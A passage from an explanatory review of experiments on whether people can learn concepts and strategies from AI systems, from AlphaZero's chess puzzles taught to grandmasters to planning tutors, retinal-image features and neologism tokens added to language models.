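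A player can read and dispute this kind of explanation, which is a great advantage over a list of 16,384 numbers. But a motif can predict which continuations are good without being the reason the engine chooses them. BinProp also has to put every motif into existing words. Schut and colleagues avoided this restriction by teaching their concepts through prototypes, without describing them.

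## Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues gave the puzzles that passed their filters to four of the best chess players in the world. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess by the blogger jk_182, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik was world champion in the 2000s, Hou has been women's world champion, and Vachier-Lagrave has been world champion at blitz, a very fast form of the game. Gukesh won the main world title in 2024, after the study. Schut and colleagues wanted players at this level because they suspected that only people at the frontier of human chess could learn ideas beyond it. Their reasoning came from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's view that people learn best from tasks they can do with help but not yet alone.

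In the first phase, each player chose a move in 12 or 16 positions, four for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they saw the same positions again with AlphaZero's move and the continuations it had calculated. In the third, they chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. They wrote down their thoughts at every stage. According to the preprint, they worked at home, with two hours for each set of puzzles and one hour for studying AlphaZero's lines. Schut and colleagues marked a correct move as wrong if the player's reasoning was wrong, which reduced the effect of lucky guesses but meant that someone had to judge the reasoning.

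The exercise was familiar because chess coaches also teach with sets of puzzles on a single theme. A coach can tell students the theme, such as pins, but the grandmasters saw no labels or descriptions and had to work out for themselves what the positions had in common.

### Eleven more puzzles

In the preprint, the four grandmasters' scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Schut and colleagues later published the puzzle counts behind these percentages. The bottom row of this table shows the totals.

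| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four grandmasters improved, but the third solved only two more puzzles than before, and the fourth only one more. Only the first player's gain is hard to explain as luck on its own. Schut and colleagues don't say which grandmaster got which score.

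Together, the players went from solving 25% of the puzzles to solving 47%. If the puzzle results were independent, the true improvement could plausibly be anywhere between about 4 and 40 percentage points. The real uncertainty is greater because puzzles that share a concept or a player tend to have similar results.

Schut and colleagues also counted by concept. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 of a puzzle per concept. They report a standard error of 0.12, a measure of how far chance might have shifted this average, and call the gain statistically significant. But these figures are inconsistent, because any 13 whole-number changes with that average and that mix of rises and falls have a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain might still pass a conventional test of significance, but by a much smaller margin. A cruder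 test counts only the direction of the changes. If rises and falls were equally likely, ten changes would split at least as unevenly as eight to two about 11% of the time.

The scores probably rose for some reason other than luck, then, although nobody can say by how much. It is harder to tell whether they rose because the players had learned AlphaZero's concepts.

### A bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice

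One of the published puzzles shows what a player had to find. Its moves are written in chess notation, which names each square by a letter for its column and a number for its row. B stands for bishop, N for knight and Q for queen, and a move that starts with a lowercase letter is a pawn move. An "x" marks a capture, and "O-O" means castling, which moves the king to safety near the corner.

It is White's ninth move. The grandmaster put a bishop on e3, which is a natural choice because it brings a piece into play and helps control the centre. AlphaZero put the bishop on g5 instead, and this is one of the continuations it calculated:

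| Move | White | Black | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Bg5 | h6 | White's bishop advances, and Black attacks it with a pawn. |
| 10 | Be3 | O-O | The bishop retreats to the grandmaster's square, and Black castles. |
| 11 | Nxd4 | exd4 | The players exchange knights. |
| 12 | Qxd4 | Ng4 | White's queen takes a pawn. Black's knight steps aside, so that the bishop behind it attacks the queen. |
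| 13 | hxg4 | Bxd4 | White leaves the queen where it is and takes the knight. Black takes the queen. |
| 14 | Bxd4 | | White takes the bishop. |

By the tenth move, White's bishop has reached e3 anyway, and Black has had a free pawn move. This one damages Black's position, although a free move usually helps. Pawns in front of a castled king protect it, and they can't move backwards, so advancing one leaves a permanent weakness.

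The queen sacrifice works only if Black has this weakness. Players usually count a queen as nine points and a knight and bishop together as six, so the trade looks terrible for White, even with the extra pawn. White gets no quick checkmate in return and just continues bringing pieces into play. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better if Black's pawn has moved one square to h6, and lost if it has not. In a post comparing the two positions, jk_182 largely agrees.

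Club players know each part of this plan by name, including provoking a weakness and giving up a queen. The grandmaster missed the combination, as they did in a second puzzle for the same concept. In that puzzle, AlphaZero makes a modest queen move, 21.Qd2. Five moves later, in one line, it pushes a pawn from in front of its own king to a square where Black's queen can take it with check. White comes out better because the sacrifice opens the position at a bad time for Black. After studying the lines, the grandmaster explained that the queen move stops a black knight from reaching a good square, protects a pawn and prepares the later pawn push, which they called "not natural". They had solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying, and solved two of the four new ones afterwards.

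Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear exactly what the two puzzles share. They suggest that the concept involves using tactical opportunities, created by the opponent's weaknesses, for long-term and preventive aims, often by improving the placement of White's pieces.

In a Lichess discussion of the post, CheckRaiseMate found the research exciting but could see no common theme in the two positions. Another reader guessed that the theme might be giving up material to open space around the enemy king, and added that concepts are much easier to teach when they have names, as pins and skewers do. CheckRaiseMate later asked whether something that nobody can articulate is a concept at all or only "a random amalgamation of information" in the network. Strong players often recognise a kind of position long before they can describe it, so being able to articulate a concept can't be a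 general requirement. But the question is fair for this grouping, which so far is based on a vector of numbers and a handful of puzzles.

### The concepts that did not get across

The preprint also describes a concept that a player failed to learn. The concept's examples involve the moves 33.g4 and 18.a4, which push pawns on opposite sides of the board. Such advances can gain space, drive a piece away, open a line for a rook or stop an opposing pawn. The pin can be explained in one sentence, but here a learner must guess from only a few examples which purpose matters, and AlphaZero's continuations don't show which.

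On two concepts, players did worse after studying than before. Schut and colleagues list several factors that may have affected performance, including the difficulty of individual puzzles, how teachable each concept was and "overthinking". For example, a grandmaster who has just studied a dozen surprising solutions could start looking for surprises everywhere and distrust a natural move in the next set, even where AlphaZero would play it.

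### Other reasons to score higher

The same habit could also have raised scores. Schut and colleagues had selected positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, so the best move was often one that people would not consider. After seeing a dozen solutions, a player might notice this and look for quieter or stranger moves. That would help with the second set even if the player had not learned any particular concept.

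Schut and colleagues accept that this kind of priming may explain part of the improvement. They reply that top players search for non-obvious ideas all the time, so a reminder to do so should affect them less than weaker players. This is reasonable, but there was still plenty of room for a reminder to help. The player who met the position above chose the natural bishop move, and one player, possibly the same one, solved none of the first 12 puzzles.

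With a control group, Schut and colleagues could have told the difference. They compared their student networks with others trained on random positions, but made no such comparison for the grandmasters. Four more players of this strength would be hard to find, but each player could have served as their own control by studying solutions for half of their concepts and then taking the test on all of them. If scores had risen as much on the unstudied concepts, the lessons would have had only a general effect.

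Using new puzzles in the last phase kept players from simply remembering the answers, but it causes a different problem. Schut and colleagues split the puzzles at random, which is fair on average but leaves a lot to chance when each set has only four puzzles per concept. Suppose a player can solve exactly three of a concept's eight puzzles and learns nothing between the phases. The player's score will still rise in half of all possible splits, and in one split out of 14 it will go from zero to three. These chance differences tend to cancel out over 13 concepts, so the total is more reliable than the result for any one concept, including the rise from zero to two on the concept with the queen sacrifice.

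Each player also had a different set of concepts. Schut and colleagues couldn't tell beforehand which concepts people would be able to learn, so they preferred to try many. As a result, each concept has results from only one player. If that player failed to learn it, there is no way to know whether the concept was too hard or the player was tired.

The researchers did not retest the players weeks or months later, so nobody knows whether anything the players may have learned from an hour of study lasted, or whether they ever used it in a game.

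### When the right answer is AlphaZero's move

A solution counted as correct only if it agreed with AlphaZero. This is a sensible standard for testing whether people have learned AlphaZero's ideas, and AlphaZero is much stronger than any human. But the best move for AlphaZero may not be the best move for a person. White's advantage after the queen sacrifice, for example, is of little use to a player who can't find the moves that preserve it. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) notes more generally that an engine's evaluation assumes a precise sequence of best moves afterwards, and finds that such evaluations often have limited practical value for human players.

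Schut and colleagues recognise that AlphaZero learned to play as well as possible against an equally strong opponent, whereas people face opponents who get tired, run short of time or dislike certain positions. A grandmaster might fully understand AlphaZero's plan and sensibly choose a different move. That answer would be marked wrong, although the instructions to solve puzzles presumably encouraged players to look for the objectively strongest move.

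Because players scored points for matching AlphaZero's moves, the scores also can't show whether they became better at judging AlphaZero. If AlphaZero had chosen badly in one of the positions, a player who noticed and chose a better move would have scored lower than one who copied the mistake. To measure judgement, an experimenter would have to include some AlphaZero recommendations that had been independently shown to be wrong, and test whether training helped the players reject them.

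### New concepts or new weights

In a post, jk_182 suggests that the players weren't missing a concept. People often recognize a familiar idea in a position, jk_182 argues, but don't play the move because they overlook something several moves later. Weighing two ideas against each other can also be harder than finding them. On this view, AlphaZero found 9.Bg5 and the grandmaster didn't because AlphaZero calculates better.

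This plausibly explains why the players failed at first. It explains their improvement less well, since an hour's study is unlikely to make a grandmaster much better at calculation. Something else changed, unless the gain came from luck or easier puzzles.

Schut and colleagues suspect that people come to a position with fixed expectations about which concepts matter there, while AlphaZero is freer to apply any of them. It gives less weight to the value of its pieces, for example, and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. A player who learned from the puzzles to worry less about material would be changing the emphasis on a concept they already had, rather than acquiring a new one.

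Schut and colleagues would not draw this distinction so sharply. They argue that a concept related to familiar ideas can still be new if it ties those ideas to particular arrangements of pieces. They have a point, because a concept is a way of grouping cases, and knowing when to worry less about material requires telling some positions from others. A player who learns to sacrifice only in the positions where AlphaZero would has learned a new grouping, rather than just giving material less weight in every kind of position.

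An experimenter could tell these players apart by including a version of the queen sacrifice position with the pawn on h7, where the sacrifice loses. Players who had learned what makes the sacrifice work would decline it, unlike those who had only become bolder. But every puzzle in the final phase came from one of the concepts the player had studied, so nobody had to recognise a position where a concept did not apply.

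Kim and colleagues have since proposed testing directly whether a person has learned a superhuman chess concept. A model would teach the concept through conversation, using examples and quizzes that expose gaps in the person's understanding. The person would then predict whether the concept is present in each of several new positions, and the experimenter would compare these predictions with the machine's answers. This separates knowing the concept from finding the best move, which also depends on calculation. The test still treats the machine's classifications as correct.

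The grandmasters' results on new positions put them closest to the third level of possessing a concept, where a person can apply it to cases they haven't seen before. They had to find the moves without any label on the positions. But the evidence is weak, because a player who simply looked for surprising moves would have found some of the same answers, and on the best documented concept the player still missed two of the four puzzles.

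None of the grandmasters reached the top rung, where a person can explain a concept and spot its misuse. They could explain individual moves very well, as the comment on 21.Qd2 shows, but they used ordinary chess terms such as squares, pawns and threats. Those terms and AlphaZero's lines were enough to check whether 21.Qd2 is a good move. The grandmasters had no comparable way to check whether 21.Qd2 and 9.Bg5 are examples of the same concept, so they still depended on the network for that.

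### How the claims changed, and what came after

The published article is more cautious in some places than in others. In the abstract, Schut and colleagues call the work a "preliminary human study" and a "proof of concept", and say only that the results suggest the concepts lie at the frontier of human understanding. In the body, they ask for a larger study before anyone draws statistical conclusions. Yet in the significance statement, they write that the work shows machine-guided teaching "is possible at the highest human level". *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), which Kim co-wrote, describes the project as a way of teaching concepts to grandmasters to expand what they know. The cautious wording better fits the evidence of four players, 11 extra puzzles and no control group, which is enough to make the idea worth testing properly.

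Schut and colleagues suggest some improvements. Players could have more time, since world champions had little to spare. They could also play their own preferred moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies. In the first puzzle, a player who tried the queen sacrifice with the pawn on h7 would have discovered at once why the pawn matters. Players below grandmaster level might need a different kind of teaching.

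The positions could also be more varied. Lomasov and colleagues note that the work on AlphaZero's concepts used only standard chess. They study a different network, which plays at a rating of about 2750 in standard chess but closer to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. If AlphaZero's concepts depend as heavily on familiar arrangements, a player who learns them may be learning something narrower than a principle of chess. Chess960 positions would be a demanding test of whether both people and machines can transfer the concepts.

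The closest later study with strong players tested which explanations they preferred, not whether they learned from them. Press and Golubev, whose language models describe chess motifs in words, showed 15 titled players, all ranked below grandmaster, pairs of explanations for why one position was better than another. In 232 judgements, the players preferred explanations made with the new method about 60% of the time, but the margin of error ran from 48% to 71%, so they may have had no real preference. When two players judged the same pair, they agreed only 63% of the time. Even experts seem to differ often about which explanation is better, so their approval is an uncertain guide to whether an explanation would teach them anything.

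Press and Golubev built the kind of test positions the grandmaster study lacked. For each good continuation, they made "nearby negatives", positions that begin the same way but in which a later weak move loses the advantage. One proposed motif was that Black has a pawn on d6. It separated the first good and bad examples, but it was also true of a nearby negative, so it could not be what made the good position good. They used these positions to score language models, but a teacher could also use them to test whether a person has learned a concept or only a surface feature that happens to go with it.

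No replication of the grandmaster study appears to have been published by December 2026. Schut and colleagues withheld the players' individual answers to protect their privacy, so outsiders can't reanalyse the results. But they published all the puzzles, so other researchers could give these to a few dozen strong players, teach half of them with AlphaZero's solutions and the other half with solutions to unrelated positions, and compare the two groups' scores.

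## Larger experiments on people learning strategies and categories from machines

Some experiments have hundreds of participants and proper comparison groups, but they teach much simpler lessons than AlphaZero's. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would learn a game's best strategy from machines and keep passing it on once the machines had gone. The 1,155 participants, recruited online, played a short game in which the best strategy begins with losses.

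### A strategy that begins with losses

The player moves through a network of 12 nodes connected by arrows. Each arrow is worth −50, 0, 100, 200 or 400 points, and the player makes ten moves. They can see only the arrows leading out of their current node. They start, without knowing it, on the lowest of four levels, where they can go back and forth along 200-point arrows and collect at most 2,000 points. The 400-point arrows are all on the top level, and getting there requires at least three losses of 50 points. A perfect game is therefore worth 3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650 points. Most people refuse the losses, and one participant wrote that "Picking the negative point options makes no sense".

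Brinkmann and colleagues formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Fifteen populations were entirely human. In the other 15, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines, small neural networks that learned by trial and error for about five minutes. In that time a person could practise on six of the task's networks and a machine on about 1,000. The machines also settled on the safe 200-point moves at first and found the better strategy later.

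Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the generation before and chose one to learn from. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones. On each of four networks, they watched their chosen player's solution, repeated it and then tried the network alone. They then solved four new networks without help. Nobody saw the same network twice, so this tested whether players could apply what they had learned to new networks. These solutions became lessons for the next generation.

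In the human-only populations, one person out of 600 found the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed populations, 90% of the first learners chose a machine as their teacher. The strategy survived to the last generation in nine of these 15 populations. In the other six, someone learned it, but it later died out.

A population counted as having the strategy if its best player averaged more than 2,000 points, so the strategy's survival could depend on one person. In the last generation, players averaged about 1,815 points in the mixed populations and 1,586 in the human-only ones. The strategy had clearly survived without the machines, but it was fading, as the difference had shrunk to 229 points from 405 three generations earlier, when players learned directly from the machines.

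Many learners could also say what they were doing. After their lesson, 39.8% of those in mixed populations described accepting losses on purpose, compared with 1.9% in human-only populations. The share in mixed populations was between about 30% and 50% in every generation. Players never saw one another's descriptions, so these learners based theirs on the moves alone.

They learned a rule they could state with concepts they already had, since everyone understands giving something up now to gain more later. In the first generation of the human-only populations, about seven of the 120 players wrote about accepting losses, although none of them mastered the strategy. People mainly lacked a reason to try it for long enough to see the gains.

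The experiment also gave players no chance to learn when the rule fails. Brinkmann and colleagues had already removed the roughly 9% of generated networks in which avoiding losses would have scored higher. A player who took every loss blindly therefore scored as well as one who understood why the losses were worthwhile.

### Three conditions for a discovery to last

Brinkmann and colleagues propose that a machine's discovery will change how people solve problems only if it meets three conditions. It must be hard enough that people seldom find it themselves, but easy enough for them to learn and pass on. Its advantage must also be visible, so that learners know whom to copy.

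The researchers needed ten rounds of pilot studies to design a game that met the first two conditions together. In the earliest version, people could not repeat the strategy after seeing it. With written instructions, four out of ten could. Most people could learn the strategy in a simpler game, but some players then found it without a teacher. People struggled with versions that required an exact number of losses, so the final game only required them to take every available loss. Even then, nine of the 20 learners in the last pilot followed the strategy without error. The main experiment is good evidence that people can preserve a machine's discovery when it is neither too easy nor too hard, but it cannot show how often real discoveries fall within that range.

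A simple calculation shows why the third condition matters. Suppose that three of the eight players in the first generation know the strategy, and that half of the people who watch a good player learn it. If learners chose their teachers at random, the expected share who knew the strategy would halve with each generation, from 3/8 to 3/128, or about 2%, by the last. But each learner sees the scores of five players, and 55 of the 56 possible groups of five include at least one who knows the strategy. Almost every learner can therefore choose a good teacher, so about half of each generation would keep learning it. Brinkmann and colleagues found the same contrast in a computer simulation, where learners who chose at random lost the machines' strategy almost completely.

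Brinkmann and colleagues give AlphaFold as an example of a success that people have not absorbed. It easily meets the first and third conditions, since its predictions of protein shapes were beyond human ability and their value is obvious. But they say it has not given people new intuitions about how proteins fold, whereas Go players have learned from AlphaGo. They therefore class it as a discovery that people can neither learn nor preserve, at least so far. They base this on what has happened, and did not try to teach anyone what AlphaFold had learned. Biologists may lack these intuitions because the patterns are too complicated for a person to learn, or because nobody has yet extracted them in a form that a person could study.

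### Teaching people where to look first

A machine can also teach people how to think about a decision instead of which option to choose. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* (Callaway, Jain and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a game in which a spider crosses a web in three steps and the player wins or loses money at each place it visits. The amounts are hidden, but the player can pay $1 to reveal one. The first step is worth between −$4 and +$4, the second between −$8 and +$8, and the third between −$48 and +$48.

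The researchers used an algorithm to calculate the best way to plan. It begins at the end. The player should inspect the possible final places first, and if one of them holds $48, go straight there without looking at anything on the way. The same calculation tells a tutoring program how bad each of a player's clicks is:

loss(b, c) = max Q(b, c′) − Q(b, c)

Here b is what the player knows so far, and c is the click they make. Q(b, c) is the amount they can expect to win after that click, minus all fees, if they plan perfectly from then on. The maximum is over every option c′ open to them, including stopping. If the best option is worth $30 and the player's click is worth $27, the loss is $3. The tutor then makes the player wait and highlights the places they should have inspected. The wait is longer when the loss is larger.

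Participants practised with this feedback on their planning, with feedback only on their moves ("You should have moved left"), or with no feedback. They then took a test without help. In the scores below, 0 is the score for choosing routes at random, and 100 is the score of the best strategy or a close approximation to it.

| Test | Feedback on planning | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
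| The same game | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Planning a five-step flight | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Planning the flight a day after training | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| A game whose three steps matter equally | 77.2 | 63.0 | 59.0 |
| Planning a cheap road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

Each group had about 50 people in the first test, 100 in each flight test, 60 in the fourth test and 240 in the last. Participants in the fourth test had trained on that game instead of the original one.

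The advantage on the flight task is solid evidence of transfer to harder problems, and it lasted at least a day. The advantage was smaller on the road trip task, which looked less like the game. Hotel prices varied widely only in cities with an airport, where the trip had to end, so it again made sense to start planning from the end. People who had trained with feedback on their planning looked up an airport hotel first on 46% of trips, compared with 39% for the other two groups that had practised the game. Their advantage over the group with feedback on moves could easily be due to chance. They had also just answered questions about how the lesson might apply to a road trip, a hint people seldom get outside an experiment.

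People who practised without feedback planned from the end on 66% of trials in the first test, so people can discover this strategy on their own. The tutor raised the rate to 98%. In a further experiment with 417 people, Callaway and colleagues separated the waiting times from the advice. People who received both scored 87.5, compared with 75.8 for practice alone and 71.8 for advice alone. Telling people what they should have done therefore did not help without a waiting-time penalty for doing something else.

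This resembles training a habit more than explaining an idea, and a later test supports that reading. When Callaway and colleagues moved participants to a setting where starting at the end had no special advantage, the participants still started there. The researchers conclude that participants had learned a particular strategy without gaining insight into the structure of the game. They also think such tutors should not be used in practice until researchers find a way to teach people where a strategy applies.

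### Telling men's eyes from women's

Learning to recognise a category is closer to acquiring a concept than learning a strategy is. Eye doctors cannot tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, but neural networks can. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues trained a network to do this, then tried to teach people what it had learned.

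They began with saliency maps and with images that the network had altered to look more male or more female. The altered male eyes had thicker blood vessels and a sharper optic disc, the bright spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. From these impressions, the researchers wrote down 14 measurable hypotheses. Nine held up on 100 new photographs, and five of those nine held up again on 400 more. On average, male eyes have longer vessels with more branches and more nodes, vessels that cover more of the upper outer part of the retina, and a darker area around the optic disc.

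This procedure deals well with the weakness of saliency maps that Kim's work exposed. Delavari and colleagues used the maps only to generate guesses, which they then checked against patients' recorded sex. The five differences are therefore real whether or not the network relies on them.

In the teaching experiment, 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of eye photographs saw pairs of them and picked the male eye in each. At first, both groups were guessing. They then trained for about 15 minutes, with a short presentation of the differences followed by 50 practice pairs with the correct answers. In a second test of 100 pairs, without answers, the ophthalmologists' accuracy rose from 51.6% to 65.9% and the novices' from 52.0% to 66.2%. The network would rank a male eye above a female one in 66% of pairs from one set of photographs and 73% from another.

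Years of looking at retinas gave the doctors no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with an older study of how people tell the sex of day-old chicks, a skill thought to require long experience. Once researchers had identified and explained the distinguishing feature, novices quickly matched professionals. In both cases, the feature was much harder to find than to learn.

It is less clear that people learned the five features they were taught, because the differences between male and female eyes are small. In the larger set of photographs, male eyes had about 349 nodes in their vessels and female eyes 333, with much overlap. If the counts are normally distributed, someone who could count nodes perfectly and always chose the eye with more would be right about 58% of the time. Combining all five features perfectly would give about 65% if they were independent, but they are not, because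 longer vessels tend to have more branches. Yet people reached 66% by eye. Either the test photographs showed unusually large differences, or the participants picked up cues from the practice pairs that they had not been taught. The study had no group that practised without the presentation, which would have helped to settle this. Delavari and colleagues also do not report whether any practice photographs reappeared in the test.

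Participants probably learned a stated rule of thumb and some unstated skill at recognising cases. They already had the concepts of male and female, and the descriptions used familiar words such as "darker", but they could now distinguish the sexes in these images, which no doctor had been able to do. The patients' records could also show them when the network was wrong, whereas the grandmasters had only AlphaZero's answers.

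VCHRI's *novel ai model explains retinal sex difference* (2024), a news article from a Vancouver research institute, has an overstated headline. A network trained in 2018 on about 1.8 million images would order 97% of pairs correctly, so most of what the best networks detect is still unexplained.

### Putting experts' know-how into words

Some knowledge is hard to teach because the people who have it cannot describe it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model could describe it for them. The model is used here to explain a skill that people already have rather than to provide a new one.

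The researchers used online mathematics lessons in which a primary school pupil makes a mistake. For each lesson, an expert teacher had written a reply to the pupil. The researchers gave 320 of these conversations to GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, and asked it to write out the steps in the experts' thinking. They compared the result with a three-step account of the same skill, which earlier researchers had produced from interviews with four expert tutors.

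Cho and colleagues then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics. Each read one of the guides, or none, and saw three worked examples before replying to five pupils' mistakes that had not appeared in the training. After exclusions, each group had 85 to 99 people. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers subtracted the average from the score of an expert's reply to the same mistake.

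| Guide | How far novices fell short of experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| The experts' own account | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's account, written without seeing the conversations | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's account of the conversations, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's account of the conversations, with no limit | −0.09 |

The last group did slightly better than the experts on average, and it closed the gap by 0.52 points more than the group with the experts' own account. This comparison is fair because both groups had a guide and the same examples. But about four-fifths of the extra gain was in caring, and the difference in usefulness could have been due to chance. GPT-4o's guide included instructions to acknowledge the pupil's effort near the start and to end with encouragement. About 60% of the replies written with it opened with a phrase such as "Great job", compared with about 40% of those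 written with the guide GPT-4o wrote without the conversations.

Anyone can learn to open with praise in a minute, and experts hardly need a machine to put that habit into words. Another comparison also suggests that the guide may have added little to common advice. When GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, general tips from a college's tutoring website brought its overall scores to about the same level as the guide drawn from expert conversations, although the guide produced more useful replies. The study did not test those tips with the novices.

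The scoring also deserves some caution. Experienced tutors who rated a sample of replies agreed fairly well with GPT-4o on how caring the replies were (a correlation of 0.79) but less well on how useful they were (0.54). No pupil read the replies, so the experiment cannot show whether any child would have learned more from them.

### Learning a rule, or only getting the answer

Explanations can also help people predict what an AI system will decide. In *Transferable XAI*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026) used systems whose decisions can be approximated by adding up weighted factors, as in a heart disease risk score. Someone who has learned those weights may wrongly apply them to diabetes, so the researchers taught people how the weights change from one disease to the other. For example, if body mass index counts for 2 points in both scores, while chest pain counts for 6 in one and 1 in the other,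 a person who knows the first score only needs to learn the change for chest pain.

Participants who learned the changes predicted the second system's decisions and remembered its factors better than those who studied the two systems separately, but they found it more demanding. They had learned a rule and how to adapt it, which is more than people had to learn in most of the other experiments. As with the grandmasters, the test counted agreement with the machine as correct, even when the machine was wrong.

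People often use AI just to get an answer, and this can leave them worse off when they no longer have it. In the first experiment of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 191 people could use GPT-5 while solving 12 fraction problems, and 163 others worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. The people who had used it did worse on three further problems and were less persistent. The groups were assigned at random, so the assistant is the likely cause, although three problems make a short test.

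*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People asked for help more often when it was easy to get, and those who asked did worse once it was no longer available. The second finding is a correlation, and it may only reflect weaker solvers asking for help more often.

A correct answer from an AI may change someone's mind without helping them judge the next case. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) argues that researchers should test separately whether AI corrects a person's belief, whether the person then judges new claims better, and whether that improvement lasts. It cites an experiment by Rani and colleagues in which people judged claims more accurately with AI's help, but the judgements they made before receiving that help did not detectably improve over several sessions.

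Most experiments on people working with AI give them little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined 74 such experiments in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) and found that only ten told participants what the right answer had been. A typical study lasted one session of about 30 cases, with no practice.

Feedback on the right answers seems to matter most when the AI explains itself. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, though the margin of error includes zero. None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. Berger and colleagues interpret this to mean that explanations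 help mainly when people can find out how reliable the AI is. In three studies with detailed enough records, participants gradually learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, but only when the task gave them informative signals.

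## New words for concepts inside language models

The researchers who taught people to tell men's retinas from women's could describe the differences in familiar words, such as "longer" and "darker". In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue that familiar words will not be enough to explain language models. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to share a concept. If so, interpretability researchers have a communication problem, which they could solve by coining words, as people often do.

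A good new word would be neither too detailed nor too general. People would hardly ever reuse a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, while "thing" applies to everything and so conveys almost nothing. Explanations of AI can go wrong in the same two ways. A full record of a network's calculations is so detailed that it is hard to reuse, while the remark that AlphaZero will give up pieces for a better position is too vague to help anyone decide whether to trust a particular move.

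New names might also stop researchers from seeing only what they expect. In 2017 OpenAI reported a single unit in a network whose activity roughly followed whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". That name suggests that the network has the human concept of sentiment. An invented name would remind people that they still have to find out how the network's concept differs from the human one.

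One objection is that people can describe anything new with enough old words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim largely accept this, but reply that the descriptions would be too clumsy to use. Someone who lacked the word "house" would have to describe one every time, and could not form "houseboat". This makes their argument weaker than their paper's title suggests. If long descriptions always exist, the new words are abbreviations, and people lack a manageable way to express a machine's concepts, which is still a serious obstacle because human memory is limited.

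They also argue that the gap won't close by itself as models improve, and that superhuman systems will widen it, because people by definition don't yet know how to do what such systems do. But, as with AlphaZero, greater ability doesn't necessarily mean that a system has concepts people lack.

### Adding one word to a model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it stores an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token to the rest of the network. Neologism learning adds one token to this vocabulary:

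1. Researchers create a token, such as "~short", and copy its starting embedding from an unrelated word.
2. They freeze the model, so that training can change only the new embedding.
3. They add "Give me a ~short answer" to many questions. They pair each question with a chosen answer that shows the concept and a rejected answer that does not.
4. They adjust the embedding until the model favours the chosen answers.

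Anyone who leaves the new word out of their prompt still gets the original model. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, applied the method to a model called Mistral 7B, where the new word consists of 4,096 numbers. Their training reduces a quantity that simplifies to

loss = −log σ(β(Δc − Δr)) − log σ(βΔc)

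Here Δc is how much the new embedding has raised the logarithm of the chosen answer's probability compared with the original model, and Δr is the same for the rejected answer. The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, here 0.2. Before training, both changes are zero and the loss is 1.39. If Δc rises to 10 and Δr falls to −10, the loss drops to 0.15. If they fall to −10 and −30, the difference between them is still 20, but the loss is 2.15. The second term therefore keeps the model from favoring the chosen answer merely by making the rejected one even less likely.

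Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim first tried the method on Gemma, a small model from Google. Two of their words let people tell the model what they wanted. One helped it write answers of a requested length, and the other made its answers more varied. When the researchers asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9, it guessed 5 and 7 so often that even 100 guesses would include a randomly chosen number only about 20% of the time. With the word for varied answers, its guesses included the number much more often.

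Only their third word conveyed a concept from machine to human. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them, and the researchers trained the word on the highest-scoring answers, using the lowest-scoring ones as rejected examples. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely good" in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one that listed ladyfingers among the ingredients for the ladyfingers. When they asked for one that was "extremely not good", it refused to give a recipe. Gemma's average scores for the two kinds of answer differed modestly, at 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

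A person can learn from this that Gemma gives lower scores to refusals and higher scores to rich language. That is worth knowing, but existing words can describe it. The researchers don't report a harder test, in which people would see pairs of answers and then try to predict Gemma's scores for new ones.

### Asking the model what its word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more thoroughly on a newer version of Gemma. For each of seven simple concepts, they trained a word on 2,100 examples and tried it on 100 new questions. They measured how much of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples the word closed:

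gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (score of training examples − usual score)

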